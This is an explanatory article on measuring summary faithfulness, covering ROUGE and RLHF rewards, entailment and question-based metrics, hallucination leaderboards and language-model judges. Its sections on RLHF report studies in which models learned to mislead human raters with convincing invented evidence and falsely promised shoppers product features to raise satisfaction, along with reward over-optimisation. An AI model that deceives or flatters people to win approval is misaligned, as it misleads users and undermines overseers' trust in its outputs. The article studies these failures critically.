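It's plausible that developers who compete on such tests end up with models that guess, but the argument for this isn't based on an experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate the two empirically.

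### ROUGE as a reward

Researchers have also trained models directly to raise their ROUGE scores. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues had a model write two summaries of each article, one by always choosing the most probable next word and one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training made the second summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the first's, and less probable if it was lower.

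One study trained versions of the same model on CNN/DailyMail to maximize likelihood, ROUGE-L, or both. Five Mechanical Turk workers then rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, each version's summaries of 100 articles.

| Training signal | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

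The model trained only on ROUGE got the best ROUGE scores but wrote the worst summaries. One of its summaries, about the racing driver Jenson Button, scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1 even though it breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The model trained on likelihood scored 41.6 for its summary of the same story.

The version trained on both signals makes errors that are harder to spot than those fragments. It wrote that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the team-mates in the article are Hamilton and Rosberg, and the 11 races were not all in Bahrain. Adding likelihood made the summaries readable again, but neither signal measured whether they were faithful to the article, and the workers didn't rate faithfulness separately.

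### A model of people's preferences

Stiennon and colleagues tried a different reward in 2020. They had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model scores each summary, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other, as with Elo ratings. They then trained a summariser to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original summariser. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

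People preferred summaries from the model trained on preferences to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate references. Stiennon and colleagues also generated many summaries per post and kept the one that scored best on either ROUGE or the reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than that of the summaries chosen by the reward model. ROUGE matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% from the model trained on preferences, which is no better than chance.

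The reward model also had limits. When the researchers weakened the penalty and optimised harder for reward, people first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually higher rewards corresponded to worse summaries.

### When raters accept wrong answers

People's approval is an imperfect measure of truth because people miss errors, especially in assertive text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes this worse. One of their small models chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs.

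For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple checks that people had made in a pilot study. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the story, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

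| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that training barely improved correctness, and that with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points. After training with the specific reward, readers' judgements were wrong more than half the time. The model had also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often.

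However, the training setup made it very hard for the model to learn to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The answering model was given only about the first 480 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. In their rerun of the original setup, the model learned to pick the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

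Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the stories still cut short, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories mattered. They did not repeat the human ratings or the other two experiments. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

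In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice and that a reward model without the story imitates a rater who has no time to read it. Real raters do skip the source, so this defence has some force. But most of the questions were also unanswerable for the model, a situation developers would normally try to avoid. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to persuade when its reward can't detect the truth, but it is little help in estimating how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

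### Promises to shoppers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shop in which an assistant had information about the products but the user could see only the price. They trained small Llama models to maximise the user's immediate satisfaction. The figures below show how often one of these models said that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted.

| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
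|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Liang and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products and measured how closely the probabilities it assigned to the answers matched its statements to users. The match became much weaker, which suggests that training changed the model's statements more than its ability to work out the facts.

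An honest assistant would have disappointed some of these users, and they couldn't check its claims, so the setup almost guaranteed that the reward would favour false promises. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, misleading half-truths and unverified claims each rose by 27% to 58% in the shop, but by only 8% to 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

### Summaries that reverse their source

Training on preferences can also make a model's summary state the opposite of what the document says. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models treat as true or acceptable, and the other conflicted with it. For each of 22 models or training stages, they calculated the percentage of summaries that were faithful for each version, then subtracted the figure for the conflicting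 documents from the figure for the agreeing ones.

For Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example answers. It grew to 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On documents about subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that reversed the claim without any notice rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

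Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as making up content that is absent from the source. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, a reversed claim is an intrinsic hallucination. Such a claim may still be true, since many of the conflicting documents contained falsehoods. Preference training could therefore have made the summaries more factual but less faithful, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know what a document claims.

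The documents were artificial and presented their claims as the findings of large studies. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. Many others were unfaithful, usually because they softened the claim.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

Wen and colleagues explain their result by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Part of the effect is simple statistics. Suppose that a measure and its target have a correlation of ρ and a linear relationship, and that both are in standard deviations from their averages. A text that scores *m* on the measure will on average score only ρ*m* on the target, leaving a gap of

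(1 − ρ)*m*,

which grows with *m*. The best of 16 random candidates is typically about 1.8 standard deviations above average on the measure. If ρ is 0.2, roughly the correlation between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness on XSum, it will be only about 0.35 above average on the target.

The target still improves in this example, though slowly. It gets worse when training produces texts for which the old correlation no longer holds. A high ROUGE score is weak evidence of quality among ordinary summaries, but those summaries don't contain fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has". Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty meant to keep the model close to the kinds of text that the reward model has seen.

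Optimising for raters' approval tends to favour polish over accuracy because raters notice polish more easily. Even if every rater considers factual errors worse than awkward sentences, a factual error that few of them notice can lower the average score less than an awkward sentence that all of them notice. Training will then do more to improve the sentence than to correct the error.

### Rewards that improve accuracy

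Training on preferences does not inevitably produce these errors. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate how faithful each summary was to the original post, and the models trained on preferences did better than those trained by imitation. In 97.2% of cases, the larger reward model also scored a reference summary above a copy with the participants' roles reversed. The researchers had trained their raters and given them regular feedback, which probably helped. The raters may still have missed some errors, but the role-reversal result shows that a reward model can learn to detect small changes that alter the meaning. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and direct preference optimisation reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

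Rewarding correctness itself works better where a program can check it. When Wen and colleagues did this, their models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For summaries, *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added an entailment score to the ROUGE reward, which raised scores on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and METEOR, another reference-based metric. Those scores don't show whether the summaries were more faithful.

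Zahraei and colleagues measured faithfulness directly after changing the preference data. Removing the safety examples from the training of an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the faithfulness gap between agreeing and conflicting documents only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. In a separate test, they rebuilt the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries of conflicting documents and repeated the preference training, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

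## Do metrics that check the source do better?

A score can reliably identify faithful summaries only if it depends on the source. ROUGE normally compares a summary with a reference, but the formula works on any two texts. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020) applied it to different pairs of texts, using the 2,000 XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotators check.

| What ROUGE-1 compares the summary with | Correlation with faithfulness |
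|---|---|
| The reference | 0.199 |
| The whole article | −0.047 |
| The two article sentences that match it best | 0.361 |

With the best-matching sentences, a randomly chosen faithful summary should outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 75% of the time. The same calculation gave 63% for the reference.

Comparing a summary with the whole article works badly because the F1 score depends heavily on the article's length. F1 divides twice the number of matching words by the combined length of both texts. A 20-word summary therefore scores 9.5 out of 100 (2 × 20/420) if all its words occur in a 400-word article, but 11.8 (2 × 10/170) if only ten of them occur in a 150-word article.

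The improvement may not hold on other data. When Durmus and colleagues used ROUGE-1 to compare their 286 XSum sentences with the source sentences, the scores had a correlation of −0.03 with faithfulness. They averaged the scores over all the source sentences, but using only the best match did no better. They had removed nonsensical sentences, which may again have weakened the correlation.

### Entailment metrics

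Word overlap can't show who did what. An entailment metric is designed to capture this, using a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second. The model takes the article as the first text and the summary as the second, and the score is the model's probability that the article entails the summary.

The entailment score had a correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues, but Durmus and colleagues found no correlation in their data using a different entailment model. They suspect that such models rely partly on words that the article and summary share. In one of their examples, the article said that hospital staff in Wrexham were under "considerable pressure", and the summary said that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate". The model gave a 73% probability that the article entailed the summary.

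FactCC, another metric of this kind, is a model trained to tell correct sentences from altered ones. Its developers made the altered sentences by taking sentences from articles and swapping names, numbers and pronouns or adding negations. That training should help FactCC catch swaps, such as the wrong politician's name, but most errors in the XSum summaries are additions. This may be why Koto and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.042 on those summaries.

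### Question-answering metrics

A question-answering metric breaks the comparison into smaller parts. *FEQA*, the metric that Durmus and colleagues proposed, works in four steps:

1. A program picks out the names and other noun phrases in the summary.
2. For each phrase, a language model writes a question that the phrase answers.
3. A second model looks for the answer in the source document, and may find none.
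4. The program compares each pair of answers by the words they share, and averages the results.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) proposed a similar metric, QAGS, in which a model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Other versions also check the questions. In one that *TRUE* (2022) describes, a question counts only if a model can recover roughly the original phrase from the summary.

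The table applies the method to the false sentence that scored 87.5 on ROUGE-1, "Sadiq Khan will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". It uses three questions and assumes that both models work perfectly.

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the article | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will contest the London mayoral election for the Conservatives? | Sadiq Khan | Zac Goldsmith | 0 |
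| Which party will Sadiq Khan represent? | The Conservatives | Labour | 0 |
| In what year is the election? | 2016 | None | 0 |

The false sentence scores 0. Restoring Goldsmith's name makes the first two answers match and raises the score to 0.67. The sentence still loses a third of the marks for the unsupported year, even though that year is in the BBC's own sentence. A developer can also see from the mismatched answers what is wrong with the summary, which a single ROUGE score does not show.

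The last step compares the answers with the same F1 formula as ROUGE-1, so it has some of the same problems. "Nigel Goldsmith" scores 0.5 against "Zac Goldsmith", a different person, while "Donald Trump" scores only 0.4 against "the President of the United States Donald Trump", the same person.

The models behind question-based metrics also make mistakes. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that about 94% were sound, but the answering model handled only 78% correctly. The method is slow too. Koto and colleagues estimate that scoring one system on the CNN/DailyMail test set takes about 229,800 questions.

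It is unclear whether question-answering metrics are better than entailment. *FEQA* had a correlation of 0.32 with faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum in its developers' own data, where entailment failed. On the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, entailment did much better than two question-answering metrics, which had correlations of 0.044 and 0.270. Researchers often test a new metric on data they collected themselves, and the models inside these metrics differ, so these results don't settle which approach is better in principle.

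### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-by-claim checker splits the summary into short statements and tests each against the source, usually with an entailment model or a prompted language model. It then combines the verdicts, for example by taking the share of supported claims. The false sentence about Khan might become three claims:

- Sadiq Khan will contest the London mayoral election.
- Sadiq Khan is the Conservative candidate.
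- The election is in 2016.

The article broadly supports the first claim, contradicts the second and doesn't give the year, so the sentence scores 1/3. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, the sentence fails if even one claim is unsupported.

Whether the program catches the error depends on how it splits the sentence. If the second claim were "The Conservatives have a candidate for mayor", the article would support it and the program would miss the error. Each claim has to be short enough to check but still include the connection that may be false, which here is the one between Khan and the party.

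### Full marks for copying

The warning from Maynez and colleagues about entailment applies to all three methods. A summary that copies the article's first sentence would probably get a perfect score. The copied sentence is faithful, so this is a problem only when developers use the score to measure overall quality. It can still be a poor summary, since a feature article may open by describing the weather.

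A developer therefore needs a second score for whether the summary covers the important content. According to *TRUE*, QuestEval also generates questions from the source and looks for the answers in the summary. A copied sentence about the weather would then score badly, although the program still has to identify which questions about the article matter.

Copying causes a subtler problem when a metric gives summaries high scores *because* they copy the source. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested FactCC and another trained entailment metric, DAE, on summaries from 16 CNN/DailyMail systems. It compared both metrics with density, which is roughly the average length of the passages a summary copies from its source.

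| Metric | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density alone tracked people's ratings about as well as DAE did. We can estimate what the trained metrics add by computing a partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together once a third is held constant. If *r*<sub>MH</sub> is the correlation between metric and human ratings, *r*<sub>MD</sub> between metric and density, and *r*<sub>DH</sub> between density and human ratings, it is

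(*r*<sub>MH</sub> − *r*<sub>MD</sub>*r*<sub>DH</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>MD</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>DH</sub>²)].

With *r*<sub>DH</sub> at about 0.38, this gives roughly 0.15 for DAE and 0.18 for FactCC, so the metrics detect only a little besides copying.

This matters most for systems that paraphrase well. Across all pairs of systems, DAE matched human judgments of which was more faithful 80% of the time, and density did so 81% of the time. Among systems that copied little and had average faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5, DAE matched them only 38% of the time and density 40%, both below chance. These last figures are rough because the group is small and its ratings are so close that any metric would have trouble ranking the systems. Still, a version trained so that density could not be predicted from its internal representation reached 59% in this group and 85% overall.

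The same paper found that metrics for chatbot replies had a similar problem with length and perplexity. Low perplexity means predictable wording, so it is a crude sign of fluency. On the PersonaChat conversations, one metric, MAUDE, correlated more strongly with perplexity (0.37) than with people's ratings (0.30). On another set of conversations, a combination of perplexity and length matched people's ratings better than any of the trained metrics, though neither feature depends on what the other person has said. These metrics rate a reply's quality rather than its faithfulness, so these results are not evidence that summary metrics reward fluency.

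### Corrections and harmless edits

A more direct test is to change a summary and see whether the score changes as it should. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics this way. They used unfaithful summaries that people had minimally corrected, and also had GPT-4 paraphrase or simplify summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should score the corrected summaries higher than the originals, while paraphrasing or simplifying should barely change the score.

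Correcting errors didn't meaningfully raise QuestEval's scores. With most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary raised the score about as much as correcting the error, or more. We would expect this from any metric that averages over sentences, because the source supports the added sentence, which raises the average. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to harmless rewordings that used a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize".

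Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses". On its own, this fragment scored more than 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries on four of the six metrics. Adding it to a summary typically raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. In one example, which they picked because the increase was large, adding the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

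People don't normally write summaries like this, so the weakness matters less when a metric only scores ordinary text. But a system trained to raise the score may produce such phrases, as happened when researchers trained systems on ROUGE.

The sixth metric, a prompted GPT-4o mini, was the hardest to fool, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include a false claim, each with one summary that repeated the claim and another that stated the truth. It scored the true but unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases. With the original articles, which supported the true summary, it scored the false one higher in only 0.2%.

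They also sorted summaries by whether a simple classifier could judge their faithfulness from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics did worse on the summaries the classifier got wrong. The metrics may rely on the same features, but some of those summaries may also be mislabeled. If a rater missed an error, a metric that detects it will be scored as wrong.

### Word overlap on hotel descriptions

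Trained metrics can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested metrics on short selling points that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. For each of 120 examples, it compared each metric's score with the share of about 20 raters who found an error.

| Metric, comparing the text with the hotel description | Correlation with raters |
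|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Shared words | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L, best version | 0.56 |
| LaBSE, a measure of similar meaning | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Counting shared words beat most of the trained metrics. It scored slightly below the newer entailment model, but with 120 examples that difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of entailment model mattered far more than the choice between entailment and word overlap, so a developer who had tried only DeBERTa would have concluded that entailment doesn't work.

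Word overlap probably does well here because the errors tend to introduce words that aren't in the source. One deliberately false example said a Dubai hotel had views of the Hudson River and Liberty Island, neither of which the description mentions. Word overlap would still miss errors that recombine the source's own words, such as "London mayor Sadiq Khan". Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation can also make the method fail, but recommend it as a check that needs little computation where nothing better is available.

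### How often do current systems write unfaithful summaries?

*FaithBench* contains human judgments of 750 summaries. Ten language models from 2024 or earlier each summarized the same 75 passages. Most of the 11 annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations. They separated "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which a reader would accept because common sense or general knowledge supports them, and from "questionable" cases that people might disagree about.

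| Model | At least one unwanted hallucination | Any kind, including benign and questionable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 85% |

The researchers chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about, so these rates are not typical. Some passages were written to trick models, for instance by describing two unrelated people with the same profession. The ranking also depends on how hallucination is defined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh when every kind counts.

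The best detector, a claim-by-claim checker called RAGAS, had a balanced accuracy of 62%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on the rest, so guessing would give 50%. Another claim-by-claim checker, TruLens, reached 61%, while GPT-4o judging whole summaries reached at most 56%. The comparison slightly favours the claim-by-claim checkers, because the test summaries were selected based on disagreements among a set of detectors that included GPT-4o, and some detectors must be wrong when they disagree.

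Human labels also leave the error rate uncertain. In a second part of the study by Schmidtová and colleagues, crowdworkers marked errors in 42% of the 496 hotel texts. But when the company's own experts checked 60 marked passages, they found no error in 32. They thought only two of the other 28 were serious enough to lead to a demand for compensation or damage the company's reputation.

### Why 1% and more than 10% can both be reported

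The best-known figures come from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. It asks models to summarise a set of articles, scores the summaries with its own detector, HHEM, and publishes the share that HHEM flags. In April 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 1.2% for GPT-4.5 Preview.

The company has since published much higher hallucination rates for the same two models, using a different detector. Its researchers built a second leaderboard around FaithJudge, a language model prompted with examples of hallucinations marked by people. This leaderboard covers answering questions and describing data as well as summarising. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best version of FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy on *FaithBench*. The *EMNLP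 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of 12.5% for o3-mini-high and 11.9% for GPT-4.5 Preview.

In late 2025 Vectara also replaced the articles on its main leaderboard. The old set had about 1,000 articles. The new one has over 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and includes legal, medical and technical documents.

| Model on the new leaderboard, late 2025 | Share of summaries flagged |
|---|---|
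| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (the lowest) | 3.3% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | Over 10% each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

The detector also seems to have changed, from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, the version listed on dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are a year out of date for the best systems.

A detector can change the reported rate a great deal by itself. Let *h* be the true share of hallucinated summaries, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is

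*th* + *f*(1 − *h*).

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries. A detector that catches 20% of these and flags no faithful summaries will report a hallucination rate of 1%. One that catches 60% but also flags 8% of the faithful summaries will report 10.6%.

But the detector probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If o3-mini-high's true rate on the old articles had been 12.5%, HHEM would have had to miss about 94% of the hallucinated summaries to report 0.8%. The documents must matter too, and Vectara finds higher rates for longer and more complex articles.

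Longer documents also allow longer summaries, which have more chances to go wrong. If each sentence has a 0.5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>.

That is 1.5% for three sentences and 11.8% for 25. A model that writes more can therefore have a higher rate than a weaker model that writes very little, even if its individual sentences are just as reliable. This may partly explain why a small model leads the new leaderboard.

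Vectara's commercial interest is a reason for caution. A test on which famous models do badly is good advertising for a detector, and the announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering readers the company's products. The articles are also private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking which summaries HHEM flagged wrongly. On the other hand, *FaithBench*, written mostly by Vectara researchers, reports that HHEM-2.1 reached only 55% balanced accuracy on its benchmark, a result the company had little reason to invent.

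## Do language-model judges also favour polished text?

FaithJudge only checks for unsupported claims, but developers also use language-model judges to rate texts as a whole. These judges are cheaper than people, but they may also overrate well-written text, as people do. GPT-4 and Claude-1 seemed to do this when Wu and Aji used them as raters.

### How a judge works

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simple prompt that gave the judge an article and two summaries and told it to reply with only the name of the best summary. The prompt didn't define "best". Other prompts list criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, or require an explanation before the verdict.

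Researchers can also read a verdict from the model's probabilities. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the probabilities that the judge's verdict is "A" or "B", then answer A's score is

*p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)).

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, computed this score for each pair once with the answers in each order, then averaged the two results. Many judges favour either the first answer or the second, and averaging cancels this out.

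What a language-model judge can check depends on the texts it is given, as it does for human raters. If it sees only the summary, it has to rely on what it learned in training. If it also has the article, it can look up a name such as "Nigel Goldsmith" there, but if it has only a reference to compare with, it may accept the unsupported year 2016. Even a judge that has the source can do little better than guessing, as GPT-4o did on *FaithBench*.

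There are two main reasons to expect a judge to favour polish. A model trained on people's preferences may learn to favour the confident, well-written text that people like. A model may also give higher scores to text that it can easily predict.

### Predictable wording

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which for a text of *N* words is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | the prompt and the earlier words)].

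A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used perplexity to measure how predictable each answer was to six open models. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The later Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did too. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. A model's own answers are usually predictable to it, so a general preference for predictable text could explain why a judge favours its own writing.

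Predictable text isn't the same as polished text. Correct grammar lowers perplexity, but so do clichés, and surprising facts raise it. The researchers also compared existing answers instead of rewording them, so the more predictable answers may have been better in other ways.

The study couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, but it did measure how much GPT-4 favoured its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference of 52 percentage points gave GPT-4 a self-preference score of 0.520, the highest of the eight models tested.

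However, an unbiased judge could get a similar score. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. Suppose its answer was better in 95% of them, people identify the better answer 92% of the time, and a judge with no self-preference does so 95% of the time, independently of them. The judge will then agree with people in 95% of the cases where they chose GPT-4's answer and 39% of those where they chose the other one. Its self-preference score will be about 0.56, because most of the people who rejected GPT-4's answer were mistaken.

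*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures quality by the judgments of three other language models. It reports that an answer's style and the judge's post-training data both influence how much a judge favours its own answers. But the three models may have the same preferences as the judges they are used to check.

Wataoka and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that GPT-4's judgments often differed from people's over style rather than clear factual errors. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 chose its own list, which began with a note that a language model can't see the objects around the user, but people preferred GPT-3.5's list, which had no such preamble.

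### Machine summaries against human ones

Fang and colleagues tested nine judges, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, on articles from the CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum datasets. To keep length from deciding the result, they used only articles whose human summary had between 95 and 105 words, and asked five models for summaries of about 100 words. The judges gave over 94,000 verdicts on pairs of human and machine summaries. A summary won only if the judge chose it in both orders; otherwise the pair counted as a tie.

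The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge also chose the machine's summary more often when it shared less wording with the human one, as measured by an average of ROUGE and BLEU scores. For example, when this average was above 0.5, Mistral chose the machine's summary less than 25% of the time, and most of the remaining verdicts were ties.

When two summaries share most of their words, they differ less, so any consistent preference between them will be weaker. A judge that favoured human writing would also show a weaker preference at high overlap. The link with overlap therefore doesn't explain why the judges preferred the machine's summaries.

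Those summaries may simply have been better, as GPT-3's were when people compared them with CNN/DailyMail's references. Fang and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness or collect human ratings, so they can't show whether the judges were wrong. The judges also favoured summaries by a Gemma model with only one billion parameters, which is the result hardest to explain by quality, because one would expect such a small model to make more mistakes than a journalist. Fang and colleagues suggest that language models' writing may share some stylistic marker that other models favour.

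The eight open judges had at most about 12 billion parameters, and the size of the ninth judge, GPT-4o mini, is not public. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that many developers use.

### Changing the style but not the facts

A better test keeps the facts the same and changes only the style. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested several such changes on people and language models. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), fake references and rich formatting swayed both. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) adds that both overlooked misinformation.

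Datta and Baitalik's own experiment is about hedging. They took 320 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and wrote every answer both as a plain statement and with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had the correct answer as a reference. When it judged one answer at a time, it was right in 99.8% of cases, and hedging made no difference. In paired comparisons, it had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

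| Pair of answers | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge should have declared a tie, but it almost always preferred the assertive one. An assertive tone almost never outweighed a factual error, though. The preference may be partly about format, since a plain statement looks more like a reference answer than "I think it's Paris" does.

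A tie-breaker like this does more harm when the judge can't tell which answer is true. Suppose that this happens in a share *u* of comparisons between a true and a false answer, and that the false answer is the more assertive in a share *a* of those. If tone always breaks the tie, the judge will choose the false answer in

*u* × *a*

of all comparisons, apart from any other mistakes. In this experiment *u* was close to zero, because the judge had the correct answer in front of it. If a judge without a reference is unsure 30% of the time, and the false answer is the more assertive in 60% of those cases, it will choose falsehoods 18% of the time. Tossing a coin in the uncertain cases would reduce this to 15%.

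The experiment also shows that a badly built test can easily exaggerate a bias. In a pilot with five questions, GPT-4o mini accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, and the difference disappeared after Datta and Baitalik rewrote them. They cite an earlier benchmark, EMBER, in which judges penalised hedging even in single answers.

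### Tone, padding and broken reasoning

Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges in October 2026 by rerunning most of the tests in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which catalogues judges' biases. For one set of maths and science questions, GPT-4 Turbo had written two correct answers to each question, one clearer and more coherent than the other. The researchers then used versions of these answers with added padding or a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often each judge chose the clearer answer, averaged over these tests.

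| Judge | Original answers | After padding or a change of tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 83% |

The 2026 models were no harder to sway than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, rewarded padding, but all five 2026 models penalised it, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. They also judged the better answer less favourably when it had an invented citation attached.

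It is debatable whether these are biases. A padded or angry solution to a maths problem is harder to follow, and an invented citation is a good reason to distrust an answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than the tone. The results suggest that new judges favour calm, concise explanations rather than ornate prose, but a false answer can also come with a calm, concise explanation.

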